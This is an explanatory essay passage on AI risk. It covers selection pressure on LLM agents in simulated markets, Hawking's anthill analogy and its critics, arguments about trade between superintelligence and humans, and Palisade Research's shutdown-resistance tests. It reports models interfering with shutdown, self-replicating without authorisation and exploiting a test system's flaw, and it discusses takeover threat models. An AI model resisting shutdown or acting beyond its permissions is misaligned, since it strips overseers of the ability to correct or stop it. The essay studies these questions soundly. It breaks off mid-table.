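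In one kind of market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the other kind, mistakes cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a small piece of text) they wrote. Average use fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. Surviving prompts included phrases such as "Silence is mandatory". Even at the end, the average agent in this market was paying 160 units to earn 100, so there was still pressure to write less.

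Accuracy fell, although nobody had rewarded wrong answers, because the model calculates better when it writes out its working. Selecting against writing therefore also selected against correct answers. When Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random in a third set of runs, accuracy ended at 67 per cent, so the rewriting of prompts doesn't explain the collapse.

The experiment supports Boudry's optimism where customers can check what they buy, since the market that fined mistakes produced accurate agents. It also shows that selection on one trait can ruin another that nobody is measuring. A real customer would soon notice a calculator that was wrong nine times in ten, but might not notice a slightly careless legal summary or an agent that was a little too reluctant to stop work. The researchers didn't test a market that charged for both mistakes and tokens, which would be closer to most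 real ones. Their agents became worse at arithmetic but not hostile, so the result shows only that competition can produce traits that neither buyer nor seller intended.

### From breeding to an ecosystem

AI systems would start to leave the breeder scenario if they could copy themselves without permission. They would evolve only if the copies also differed in ways that their own copies inherited, and if those differences made some better than others at finding computers to run on or avoiding removal.

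AI systems already appear able to copy themselves. Müller and colleagues' July reply cites one study in which AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly told to, and another in which they exploited security weaknesses to copy themselves onto other machines without authorisation. They acknowledge that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but argue that it makes an ecosystem possible. Variation might not be hard to add, since rewriting a short prompt produced very different populations in Pilgrim's markets. Surviving for long outside a laboratory would be harder, because the computers' owners would try to remove the copies.

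Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the line between breeder and ecosystem will be hard to enforce until it can be measured. They want regulators to assess how capable an AI system is of evolving, counting the model as well as the software around it. A harmless model could be part of a system that saves successful copies, alters them and runs them again.

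Escaped AI systems might not turn dangerous at once. One of Boudry's readers points out that feral dogs, unlike wolves, descend from animals people bred, and are still more likely to lick a person than to bite. AI systems might also keep their trained docility for a while. Boudry says that unless someone programmed a drive to survive or dominate, it would take thousands of generations of blind selection to evolve. But AI generations could be short. Systems that copied themselves once an hour would go through 8,760 generations in a year.

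Boudry supports the ban on releasing self-replicating agents that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose, but he thinks some will probably get loose eventually, by accident or because someone releases them. He expects well-behaved AI systems to hunt them down in an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. That record is encouraging about programs that copy themselves but less informative about programs that evolve, because most computer viruses don't mutate, as he and Friederich note.

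## Hawking's anthill and the dam

Selection could make machines dangerous without giving them any ill will. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known illustration of harm without malice when he compared humanity to ants whose anthill stands on land that a dam is about to flood.

Hawking was answering a teacher of AI and robotics, who wrote to him in 2015 when he took questions from the public on Reddit. The teacher asked about "The Terminator Conversation", which came up in every class. The teacher would tell students that the media exaggerated the dangers of AI, and that the real danger was that complicated code nobody fully understands may behave unpredictably in unusual cases. Such software, in the teacher's view, has no motives and only tries, ruthlessly, to optimize a function that people wrote. The press often presented Hawking as a believer in "evil AI", and the teacher wanted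 to know whether their views could be reconciled.

*Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces Hawking's exchange with a teacher. Hawking agreed that the media misrepresented him and wrote that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". He argued that a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at accomplishing its goals, and that people would be in trouble if those goals weren't aligned with their own. The teacher, he wrote, was probably not "an evil ant-hater who steps on ants out of malice", but if the teacher ran a hydroelectric green energy project that would flood an anthill, it would be too bad for the ants. CNN's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* (2015) reported the answer on 8 October.

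Neither the teacher nor Hawking expected software to turn evil. The teacher was worried about programs that go wrong in odd cases, while Hawking was worried about a program that works extremely well. More testing would help with the teacher's problem but not with Hawking's, because the ants in his analogy drown when the dam works exactly as its engineers intended.

In the same session, a biologist put the argument from evolution to Hawking. The biologist wrote that living things compete because billions of years of selection favoured those that reproduced, and that there was no reason to think an AI would be interested in reproducing. Hawking agreed that people should not assume an AI would have the goals of an evolved creature. He expected a conflict because of Omohundro's argument about survival and resources, which he cited, and he used the ants only to illustrate what losing that conflict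 would be like.

### From Wells to Yudkowsky

H. G. Wells had made the comparison in 1898, with Martians in place of machines. In "The Man on Putney Hill", a chapter of *The War of the Worlds*, an artilleryman tells the narrator that the invasion was never a war, "any more than there's war between man and ants". He says that ants build cities and have revolutions only until people want them out of the way.

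The artilleryman then adds that humans are "eatable ants". The Martians want people for food, and he expects them to cage and breed their captives and perhaps keep a few as pets. He plans to live in London's drains and steal nothing, so that the Martians will think of people as "harmless vermin" and not hunt them. The plan might work against indifferent Martians, but hungry ones would have an instrumental reason to look in the drains. Wells's Martians are also living creatures with appetites, so the evolved-motive argument gives no reason to doubt that they would be dangerous.

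Hawking's version closely resembles one by Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, where Hawking sat on the scientific advisory board. *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, in Scientific American's issue for the same month, also includes a hydroelectric plant, green energy and an anthill in the flood zone. One probably borrowed the example from the other, though the dates don't show which. Tegmark says more explicitly that the ants die because the builder's goals were not aligned with theirs, "and you were more powerful than the ants".

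In his 2016 talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris said that people sometimes take pains not to harm ants and step over them on the sidewalk. But when ants seriously conflict with a goal such as constructing a building, he said, "we annihilate them without a qualm". He concluded that "the slightest divergence" between our goals and those of far more competent machines could destroy us. Ants are a poor illustration of that claim, since a builder's goals and an ant's have almost nothing in common.

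Elon Musk's version of the analogy has a road instead of a dam. GearBrain's *Elon Musk is warning about AI. Again* quotes him saying in a 2018 documentary that if humanity happened to be in the way of an AI's goal, the AI would destroy it "as a matter of course, without even thinking about it". In an interview reproduced in Picciano's *Elon Musk Podcast*, the journalist Kara Swisher reminded Musk that he used to say AI would treat people like house cats. Musk replied that the anthill was meant to show only that AI doesn't need to hate us to destroy us, and he called this "a risk not a prediction". Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes another version, in which people end up like gorillas and chimpanzees, confined to small corners of the world.

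In the autumn of 2025, a decade after Hawking's answer, Yudkowsky used a similar ant analogy when he discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Soares, with the journalist Ezra Klein. Newport quotes his version in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*. In it, people who put up a skyscraper on the site of an ant heap are "not trying to kill the ants", only to build. Soares made the same point without the analogy that December, in The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025). He says the most likely result of building such an AI is that everyone on Earth dies, though not because it would hate us. When the host asked whether this included remote people in the Amazon or near the North Pole, Soares said it did.

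The biophysicist Gregory Stock doesn't believe in such scenarios, but he considers one in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (2026), an extract from his new book. He writes that within 200 years people might seem like ants to a superintelligence, which could dispose of them "even inadvertently", and asks how much we worry about a hornet nest we destroy. However, people usually destroy hornet nests on purpose, because hornets sting.

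### What each part stands for

| In Hawking's example | In the warning about AI | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The person in charge of the dam | A superintelligent AI | It can carry out its plans even if people resist |
| The ants | Humanity | People live where the plan takes effect |
| The hydroelectric project | The AI's goal | The goal gives no weight to people's survival |
| The flooding | The AI's way of reaching its goal | It is deadly to people |
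| The death of the ants | A side effect | Killing people does not help the AI |

Unlike the person in the coffee robot example, the ants can't stop the project that threatens them, as the last row shows. As long as people can interfere with an AI, it has an instrumental reason to deal with them. It could disregard them, as the builder disregards the ants, only after they had stopped being a threat.

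Retellings differ over whether the builder knows about the ants. In Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*, the engineers "don't care or even notice". The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* interprets Hawking's analogy to mean that machines could kill us by accident. In Tegmark's version, however, the plant manager discovers the anthill just before turning on the water, and floods it anyway. Telling the builder about the ants might prevent accidental deaths, but this manager already knows. Tegmark's version fits the warning about AI better, because a superintelligence would almost certainly notice eight billion people.

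### Two conclusions from one example

The anthill is often used to support two conclusions. The first is that great harm does not require malice. One example is enough to establish this, because it only has to refute the claim that anyone who destroys a whole community must hate it. The dam builder destroys a colony without hating ants, so that claim is false even if such builders are rare.

But the dam builder is human and has human motives, such as wanting electricity or a salary. Pinker or LeCun could accept everything Hawking says about the ants and reply that the example shows an evolved creature pursuing evolved wants. So the example proves that harm doesn't require malevolence, but not that it can happen without any human-like motive. Showing that requires an example in which no human does the harm. A robot lawn mower that runs over an ants' nest would be one, but the coffee robot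 is a better one because it acts against a person for the sake of its goal.

The other conclusion is that AI will in fact treat us like ants. The example describes what happens when a much stronger agent has a plan that is deadly to others and gives them no weight, but it is no evidence that an AI will have such a plan or be so indifferent. Suppose that an AI has a 50 per cent chance each of being powerful enough, having a deadly plan, and giving people no weight. The chance of all three is one in eight if they are independent and one in two if they always occur together. The example doesn't help us choose between these figures or improve on the 50 per cent estimates, which I made up.

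Musk has made the comparison with different animals, which shows how little it predicts. People are far more intelligent than cats, gorillas and ants, yet they feed the cats, crowd out the gorillas and flood the ants. The treatment depends on what people want and which animals they care about, so a gap in intelligence is not enough to predict it. In *Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give two further reasons that they consider central: humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about us "even a small amount". These are claims about AI, and the ant analogy does not reduce the need to defend them.

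### Objections to the comparison

Even the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, who builds a chapter around ants, grants that one may criticize the analogy for several reasons.

The most important difference is that ants did not design us. If they had shaped our brains so that we found ants as lovable as puppies and hurting them as painful as touching a hot stove, they would have little to fear from dams. People do design AI systems, and LeCun's empathy guardrail is an attempt to shape them in this way. Some reply that a superintelligence would be so far above us that its origins wouldn't matter, but this confuses ability with goals. If a machine cared about people, greater ability would make it better at protecting them.

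A stronger reply is that the shaping may fail. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that even if an AI mostly does what people want in training, a more capable version might not behave at all similarly. The book compares this with natural selection, which shaped people to leave offspring but didn't stop them from inventing contraception. The objection does show that our prospects, unlike the ants', depend on how well engineers do their work, but it doesn't show that we are safe.

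People can also speak and protest. This would help a great deal with Undark's engineers, who may not have noticed the anthill, but very little with Tegmark's manager, who has. If ants spelled out a plea for mercy, they would probably get public attention for a few weeks, and builders might move some dams. Whether they moved many would depend on how much they cared about the ants, or on whether the ants had something to offer in return.

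Another objection applies the evolved-motive argument to the analogy itself. Human sympathy is strongest for relatives, babies and animals with appealing faces, and evolution may explain why it seldom extends to ants. If so, our disregard for ants is a product of our evolutionary history, and a machine without that history need not share it. This is a good reason not to infer from our treatment of ants that intelligent beings in general disregard less intelligent ones. But the builder in Hawking's example needs only a lack of concern for ants, not a special disposition to ignore them, and a machine can lack concern without having evolved, as a pocket calculator does.

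Some people protect insects. In Germany, where the law protects mound-building wood ants, volunteers move nests out of the way of construction work, so even in a case like Hawking's, the anthill isn't always destroyed. But protection tends to favour species that are rare, beautiful or useful, and even someone who avoids harming an ant, like Harris's pedestrian who steps over one on the sidewalk, may work in a building that stands on a former nest.

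Finally, a superintelligence might not need what we need. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, shares many of the fears about AI but asks why a machine that came into conflict with us would stay on Earth, when the solar system is full of matter and energy. He adds that it could also negotiate, deter us or isolate itself. He is right that conflict doesn't have to lead to extermination. But having different needs would not protect us much. Ants have no use for electricity, but the dam's reservoir still drowns them because it covers the place where they live. A machine that could eventually leave would still start on Earth, and it would need some reason to spare the planet before it left.

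### What people do to real insects

People have not come close to wiping out ants. *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues, 2022) estimates that almost 20 quadrillion are alive, or about 2.5 million for each person. Measured in dry carbon, their total mass is about a fifth of humanity's and more than that of all wild birds and mammals combined.

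Taken literally, the analogy predicts many local disasters and no extinction. Ants in the remote Amazon have survived every dam so far, but Soares expects no people there to survive superintelligence. His prediction requires an AI whose projects cover the whole planet, unlike those of Hawking's dam builder. Ants are also tiny and can live almost anywhere, which are advantages that people lack. Wells's artilleryman makes this point when he says that people might pull through if they were the size of ants.

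Land insects as a whole are doing worse. *Meta-analysis reveals declines in terrestrial but increases in freshwater insect abundances* (Van Klink, Bowler and colleagues, 2020) combined surveys from 1,676 sites, many of them in Europe and North America. The number of land insects fell by about 9 per cent per decade on average, which would amount to roughly a quarter over 30 years. Trends varied widely, even between neighbouring sites. *Insect Decline in the Anthropocene* (Wagner, Grames and colleagues, 2021) attributes the losses to many pressures at once, including habitat loss, farming, pollution and climate change.

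Most of this resembles the dam. A farmer drains a meadow to make a field, and the insects there die as a side effect. But indifference doesn't always harm the weaker party. The same analysis found that freshwater insects increased by about 11 per cent per decade, perhaps partly because people cleaned up rivers, mostly for their own benefit.

Pest control looks much more like hostility, because the killing is deliberate. Bhatt, Weiss and colleagues (2015) estimated in *The effect of malaria control on Plasmodium falciparum in Africa between 2000 and 2015* that control measures had prevented 663 million cases of malaria since 2000. Insecticide-treated bed nets, which kill mosquitoes as well as keeping them out, accounted for 68 per cent of these. The people who hang the nets may well dislike mosquitoes, but preventing malaria is reason enough to use them. A farmer who sprays aphids may also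 kill bees, so a single spraying can kill some insects deliberately and others incidentally.

Moving out of the way doesn't always save a pest. The United States and its neighbours spent decades releasing sterile male flies to drive the screwworm, whose maggots eat the flesh of living cattle, as far south as Panama. They acted like the coffee robot rather than the dam builder, pursuing the fly well beyond American ranches because they expected it to return. It has since spread north again.

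People also sometimes kill insects out of real ill will, as when someone crushes a harmless beetle in disgust. Disgust probably evolved, and the evolved-motive argument gives a fair reason to expect that a machine would lack it. But disgust accounts for few of the insects that people kill, and neither the draining of the meadow nor the campaign against the screwworm depended on it.

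## What ants could sell us or ask of us

Hawking's dam builder never considers making a deal with the ants. When someone suggests that a superintelligence might trade with people instead of killing them, a common answer is that we don't trade with ants. In "We don't trade with ants", Katja Grace (2023) of the research group AI Impacts takes that answer literally and asks why we don't.

Most of what ants could offer us is work, which nobody can take from a colony by force. Someone who attacks an anthill gets only dead ants, some dirt and a few tiny mouthfuls of food. The usual explanation for why we don't trade with ants is that they are so weak that we could take anything of value they had, but Grace thinks this treats trade as a swap of things that already exist.

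### A cleaning contract for a million ants

Ants could clean the insides of pipes, check for smoke inside a wall, or dig a tunnel for a garden pipe without anyone digging up the lawn. Farmers have used them against pests since about 400 AD. Grace makes a rough estimate of whether people could afford to pay them, using the example of keeping a cafeteria floor clean.

She found a figure online that an ant eats about 2 mg a day, so a million ants would need 2 kg of food a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar. She raises the wage to $5 because foraging ants usually collect more than they eat, to feed the rest of the colony, and might want better terms before giving up foraging.

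To estimate how much work a colony could do, Grace starts with meat ants, which take weeks to strip an animal carcass. A colony that stripped a 1.5 kg bandicoot, a small marsupial, in three weeks would move about 70 g a day. Grace guesses that the crumbs on a small cafeteria's floor weigh less than a torn-up bread roll, about 50 g. She concludes that a colony could clean the floor for around $5 a day, while light cleaning by a person costs about $35 an hour in the United States.

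The two halves of the estimate imply colonies of different sizes. A million ants that ate 2 kg a day could finish the bandicoot in less than a day. A colony that lived on 70 g a day would have about 35,000 members, and feeding them sugar would cost roughly ten cents. This correction helps Grace's case by making the ants cheaper. However, $5 buys about eight and a half minutes of a human cleaner's time, which might be nearly enough to sweep a small room, and customers might object to the ants. Ants have little advantage over people in the job Grace chose, but they should do much better on the outside of a skyscraper.

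The simplest trade would require no work from the ants. They would leave our kitchen at once in exchange for a plate of honey in the garden, and both sides would gain. Grace concludes that we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them. An AI can communicate with us, whereas an ant may lack even the concepts to understand an offer, or the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes ago.

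She argues that for an AI to relate to us as we relate to ants, people would have to be better than the AI at many tasks. The AI would also have to be willing to pay well for this work but unable to tell us so, or even to warn us to get out of the way, and no one expects AI to be like that.

Grace doesn't conclude that people are safe. She accepts that an AI may eventually do everything people can, whereas ants can still do many things we can't. But she points out that AI might become very powerful before it reaches that point, and that people might have niche uses for a while. She also thinks that even an unskilled creature can offer something if it can understand a request to move.

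### Animals that understand us

Some readers replied that people can communicate with dogs and still don't trade with them. A film dog's owner keeps whatever money she earns and gives her a biscuit. People have bred dogs to obey, so they rarely need to bargain with them. Beekeepers move hives wherever they want and take the honey, often replacing it with cheap syrup. The Syrian wild ass, which is now extinct, was less cooperative, so people used horses instead.

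These cases show that communication is not enough to produce trade, but they don't show that a great difference in power prevents it. Monkeys in Bali steal tourists' belongings and return them in exchange for snacks. They can bargain because the tourists want their things back and can't easily take them. A dog is in a worse bargaining position because its owner controls its food, its movements and usually its breeding. A machine with that much control over people might not need to trade with them either.

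Another reader supported Grace with the example of mosquitoes. People could supply them with stored animal blood if they agreed never to bite anyone. This might be easier than eradicating them and would do less damage to the environment, but no such deal exists because mosquitoes can't agree to it. Even under such a deal, if someone found a cheap and harmless way to exterminate mosquitoes, people would keep supplying the blood only if they had some concern for them.

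For a deal to work, both sides also have to keep it. One reader guessed that between 0.1 and 20 per cent of people would respond to an AI's offer of "leave or die" with sabotage, even if they had no hope of winning. He would not deal with ants if he expected one in a hundred of them to chew through his wires in revenge. Even 0.1 per cent of humanity is about eight million people. But human governments make agreements with populations that include criminals, so a few saboteurs need not ruin a deal if the AI can protect itself against them. The AI might also break the deal. If people gave it something valuable while it was weak, in return for a share of what it later gained, they would need a way to make it keep its promise once it was strong.

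Another difficulty is that a householder may not need to pay ants to leave. Suppose that poisoning a colony costs $20 and the ants offer to leave for $1. He would save $19 by accepting, but he could also threaten to kill them unless they left for nothing. If they believed him, he wouldn't have to buy the poison. He might well regard their offer as extortion, since they had moved into his house without permission. Grace mentions both kinds of deal, a plate of honey and a promise not to kill the ants. Either might persuade them to go, but only the honey would make them better off than if he had never threatened them.

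### When people have nothing to sell

Another reply accepts Grace's point about communication but adds a condition. Trade with ants would require easy communication, ants that kept their bargains, and some work that they did reliably. It would also require that no technology could do the same work with fewer resources. According to this reply, people will eventually fail to meet that last condition, because a machine could use fewer resources to do anything a person does.

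*But why would the AI kill us?*, a post Soares wrote partly in answer to Grace, takes this further. It assumes an AI that doesn't care about people at all. Soares argues that once such an AI could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner, it would do so, or it would build a drone that worked without payment. People keep cows partly because they can't yet turn the raw materials into something more useful than a cow. If laboratories learn to grow good meat cheaply, the number of cows may collapse, as the number of horses did after the car was invented. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like them.

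Soares adds that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to take people apart than to watch them forever. The AI's reason would be instrumental, like the coffee robot's, and would apply even if people had something to sell. A critic replied that several AI guards for every human would use very few of a superintelligence's resources. Even if the critic is right, the AI would still need a reason to use those resources rather than kill people.

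### What comparative advantage guarantees

People who think humans will always have something to sell often appeal to comparative advantage, a principle usually credited to the economist David Ricardo. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as its advantage is proportionally larger in some things than in others.

Suppose a machine can inspect 60 pipes or write 60 reports in an hour, while a woman can inspect two pipes or write one report. The machine is far better at both tasks, but it gives up one report for each pipe it inspects, while she gives up only half a report. Both therefore gain if she inspects pipes for the machine and it writes her between half a report and one report for each pipe.

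Suppose the woman can trade each pipe inspection to the machine for three-quarters of a report. If she works alone for two hours, one on each task, she ends up with two inspections and one report. If she spends both hours on inspections, she completes four and trades two of them for 1.5 reports, so she still has two inspections and gains half a report. The machine saves half a minute, because writing 1.5 reports takes it a minute and a half and inspecting those two pipes itself would have taken two minutes.

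The principle does not guarantee that she can live on what she earns. An inspection is worth at most one minute of machine time, so an hour of her work is worth at most two. If machines are scarce and rent for $300 an hour, she can earn up to $10 an hour. If anyone can rent one for $1 an hour, she can earn at most about three cents an hour, or 33 cents for a ten-hour day. A million of Grace's ants cost $3 a day to feed. Both sides still gain from trade at the lower wage, because the relative time each needs for the two tasks has not changed.

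Comparative advantage guarantees only that a person can do at least as well with trade as without it, given what she already owns. She could refuse to trade and live off her garden, but only if she still had one. The economist Noah Smith thinks comparative advantage could preserve human jobs, unless people have to outbid machines for scarce resources such as land and electricity.

The principle also doesn't show whether the AI would gain more from trade than from seizure. At the price above, a ten-hour day of trade with her would save the machine two and a half minutes, enough to write 2.5 reports. If solar panels on her garden could power a second machine for an hour a day, that machine would write 60 reports. An AI that cared only about reports would take the garden unless her resistance, or the law, reduced its output by more than 57.5 reports a day.

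Yudkowsky makes a similar argument, pointing out that comparative advantage didn't save horses from the glue factory or let Native Americans keep their land. Europeans and Native Americans traded extensively in furs, deerskins and other goods, but this didn't stop the Europeans and their descendants from taking most of the continent.

### A little sunlight

Yudkowsky made that argument in a 2024 essay about sunlight. Some AI enthusiasts had claimed that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To keep Earth's usual light, it would have to leave a gap for about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury company LVMH, is about $77. Yudkowsky says Arnault won't send a stranger $77, though he easily could.

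Offering to sell him a biscuit for $77 would not help, even if it were worth that much to him, because he can buy one more cheaply elsewhere. Likewise, Earth would have to use its sunlight to produce more of what the AI values than the AI could produce with the same sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a strange coincidence.

His argument requires an AI that wants nearly all the light. He expects companies to build one because systems that work harder make them more money. If an AI escaped to the woods and lived quietly off a small solar panel, its makers would consider it a failure and build another. He also points to a security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the program, and had it print the answer. The test shows persistence on only one task. An AI would have a reason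 to take the last ten-billionth of the sunlight only if more energy could always help it achieve its goals, perhaps like Bostrom's machine that keeps checking its paperclips.

Critics objected to the choice of Arnault because he has given large sums to charity. He couldn't send $77 to everyone, since that would cost over $600 billion, but an AI would have only one Earth to spare. Another critic compared humanity to the founder of a company that earns $77 a year. If Arnault took over the company and made it enormously profitable, and the founder asked to keep $77 a year to avoid starving, Arnault would probably agree. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the comparison narrowly. Arnault can afford to spend $77 on anything he wants, so whether he spends it depends on what he wants and hardly at all on how rich he is.

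He is right that the size of the solar system doesn't protect us from an AI that gives us no weight. But killing us would gain an AI so little that even a tiny preference for keeping people alive could outweigh it. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, made this point in 2023 in reply to Soares. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting animals and respecting gods that most people don't believe in.

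The share of its resources that an AI would need to spend on us depends on what it would be keeping alive. A millionth of the Sun's output is about 2,200 times the sunlight that Earth now receives. A trillionth is only about 1/450 of that sunlight, and the planet would freeze if it received so little. But at 100 watts each, eight billion human bodies use 800 gigawatts, and a trillionth of the Sun's output is more than 400 times that. An AI willing to spend only a trillionth on us could therefore keep everyone alive in heated shelters, but not outdoors.

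Christiano argued that slight kindness towards weaker creatures may not be rare. Humans have it, and they are the only minds of this kind we can observe. One example is weak evidence, but he thought it was better than guesses about all possible minds. Developers also train AI systems on human writing and reward them for appearing kind. Soares and Yudkowsky think human kindness depends on so many accidents of our history that a machine is very unlikely to share it. Soares wrote that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it good goals.

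Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about a half. He thought several other causes were more likely than complete indifference. AI systems at war with one another might seize whatever they needed to win, and a weak AI might kill people because it had no safer way to stop them from interfering. These reasons are mainly instrumental, and they could outweigh a slight kindness, since an AI defeated in a war would lose far more than a billionth of its resources.

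Another objection is that an AI with many small preferences might have some nasty ones. If it devotes a trillionth of its resources to kindness, it might devote another trillionth to enjoying power over others. Even that much malevolence would matter, and some people might prefer extinction to its results. Soares also doubted that a slight wish to satisfy people's preferences would lead to anything we would recognise as kindness. An AI might grant everyone's wishes, so that only the most careful people survived. He asked whether an AI satisfying a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up.

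### Humans who serve ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 book on the ethics of AI, Conitzer reverses the usual analogy and imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them. He asks what success would look like to the ants, rather than how they could achieve it or whether the humans would obey. He answers with seven short memoirs by humans who live in such worlds.

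In the first, the narrator is building a bridge for his colony when an anteater appears. He runs at it with his spear, caring more about killing it than about his own safety, and feels deep satisfaction when it dies. Later the ants begin to die in large numbers. The humans carry on with their work, untroubled, because they have no idea what is wrong. They do every job the ants could think of giving them, but no ant could have asked them to study disease, so they never developed the science that might have saved the colonies.

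The humans in the second memoir are free to make their own plans. They still get great satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they have covered much of the land with anteater farms. They release the animals next to the colonies and spear them on the spot. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants first. This saddens the humans, but they have arranged things to get as much satisfaction as possible on average. The ants would be better off without these humans, although the humans neither hate them nor are indifferent to them.

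This resembles the story of the machine that turns everything into paperclips. But Conitzer argues that people can understand that machine and feel foolish for not predicting it, whereas the ants could not have predicted the farms and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards. He suspects that a superintelligence might harm us in a way we would never understand.

One remedy is to restrict what the humans may do. In the fifth memoir, they can study whatever they like but may take only actions that the ants would recognise. They discover that a fungus is killing the colonies. They can steer an infected ant away from its nest, but they can't make an antifungal drug, because no ant could understand what that was. The fungus spreads and many colonies collapse. In another memoir, the humans may only give the ants information. They tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't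 explain infectious disease. Conitzer compares this to proposals for an AI that only answers questions. Such an AI might be safer, but people would get only the help they could understand well enough to use.

The comparison with disease is less convincing for people than for ants. Long before anyone knew about bacteria, people knew what a plague was and wanted it to stop. A patient can accept an antibiotic without understanding how it works. People can ask for a result and leave the method to someone else, which Conitzer's ants apparently can't do. But in the second memoir, the humans choose a method that serves the satisfaction their makers gave them rather than the ants' safety. People who left the method to an AI would face the same danger, and might not recognise it if they couldn't understand the method.

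The sixth memoir describes laboratories that cover the surface of Mars. Humans have spread through the galaxy to protect the ants from new diseases, meteorites, volcanoes and eventually the ageing of the Sun. The ants, who don't know what a planet is, live on Earth just as before, because the Ant Hill is a "sacred concept" that the humans may not change. Conitzer says that some people might find this outcome acceptable. He wonders, though, whether the ants might have liked to live on other planets, even if that meant slightly different anthills, which the humans' orders forbid.

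In the last memoir, the humans try to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans do. After some controversy, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that the ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, because time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop at high speed. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand such a journey would no longer be much like an ant. If the Council decided instead to give the ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for them.

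Grace's argument and Conitzer's are compatible. A trade needs only a few shared concepts, as when ants leave a kitchen in exchange for honey, but someone who wants to help the ants as much as possible has to decide about matters the ants have no concepts for. Christiano's slightly kind AI would face the same problem. Even if it were willing to let us keep the sunlight, it would have to choose between leaving Earth as it is and giving us what it thought we would want if we knew more.

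Conitzer suspects that many researchers who talk about superintelligence don't really have in mind an AI that is to us as we are to ants. Some may expect an AI only a little cleverer than people, whose reasoning we could follow with enough effort. He finds this hard to believe, since humans appeared so recently that they are unlikely to be near the limit of intelligence, and quantum physics already seems to strain our understanding. He thinks a more realistic possibility is an AI that is far better than people at some things and worse at others. Such an AI might rapidly release an organism that killed everyone, by accident or because someone told it to, even if it couldn't devise a new scientific theory. He considers current methods for controlling AI worth pursuing because they might prevent this.

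If an AI really were to us as we are to ants, he thinks researchers would have to face some of the hardest questions in philosophy. One is whether there are moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone wants. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them, and people might feel safer leaving decisions to it. But he warns in a footnote that it might be right to let humanity gradually die out and to fill the universe with a society of lizards. People would then have to decide whether they wanted the AI to do what was right.

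## Language models told to allow a shutdown

Since 2025, researchers have been able to put real AI systems in a position rather similar to that of Russell's imaginary coffee robot. Palisade Research, an independent lab, gave language models easy maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Some of the models interfered with the shutdown and carried on with the maths.

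### Palisade's results

The newsletter Import AI (2025) described the first version of Palisade's shutdown test in May 2025. Models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI had to request problems one at a time. After the third problem, the model saw a notice that its next request would shut the computer down. It could obey and leave the task unfinished, or use its access to the computer to prevent the shutdown. Chin (2026) reports in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that OpenAI's o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to comply. When Palisade added an instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down", o3 interfered in 7 of 100.

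Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade extended the test to thirteen models and published the results in a journal in 2026. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time without the instruction to allow it. Adding the instruction to the user's message reduced the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When Palisade specified that the instruction applied even if shutdown interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when Palisade wrote that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

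Other accounts give much higher figures for Grok 4. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that its resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent under stricter wording. The discrepancy may arise because Thorstad's figures are for instructions in the user's message, while Palisade also tried putting the instruction in the system prompt.

At least one outsider has reproduced the basic effect. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a test that ran Palisade's own code on another OpenAI model, o4-mini. With the instruction in the system prompt, the model resisted in about 15 per cent of 100 runs. The margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, because the test used only 100 runs compared with Palisade's 1,000. Chin adds that Palisade tested a robot in December 2025 and again found some resistance, which instructions reduced but did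 not eliminate.

### Four explanations

The models may have learned an urge to survive, perhaps from human writing. They may have wanted to finish the maths and worked out that they couldn't do so after a shutdown, as the coffee robot does. Chin describes a third possibility, which Palisade suggested. Developers reward models for correct answers in maths and programming, so training may teach the models to get around obstacles. Finally, the models may have been unsure whether the instruction to solve the problems or the one to allow the shutdown took priority.

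These explanations make different predictions about two changes to the test.

| Explanation | If the task is already finished | If shutdown clearly has priority |
|---|---|---|
| Learned urge to survive | Resistance continues | Resistance continues, unless the model cares more about obeying |
| Instrumental wish to finish | Resistance stops | Resistance continues, unless the model cares more about obeying |
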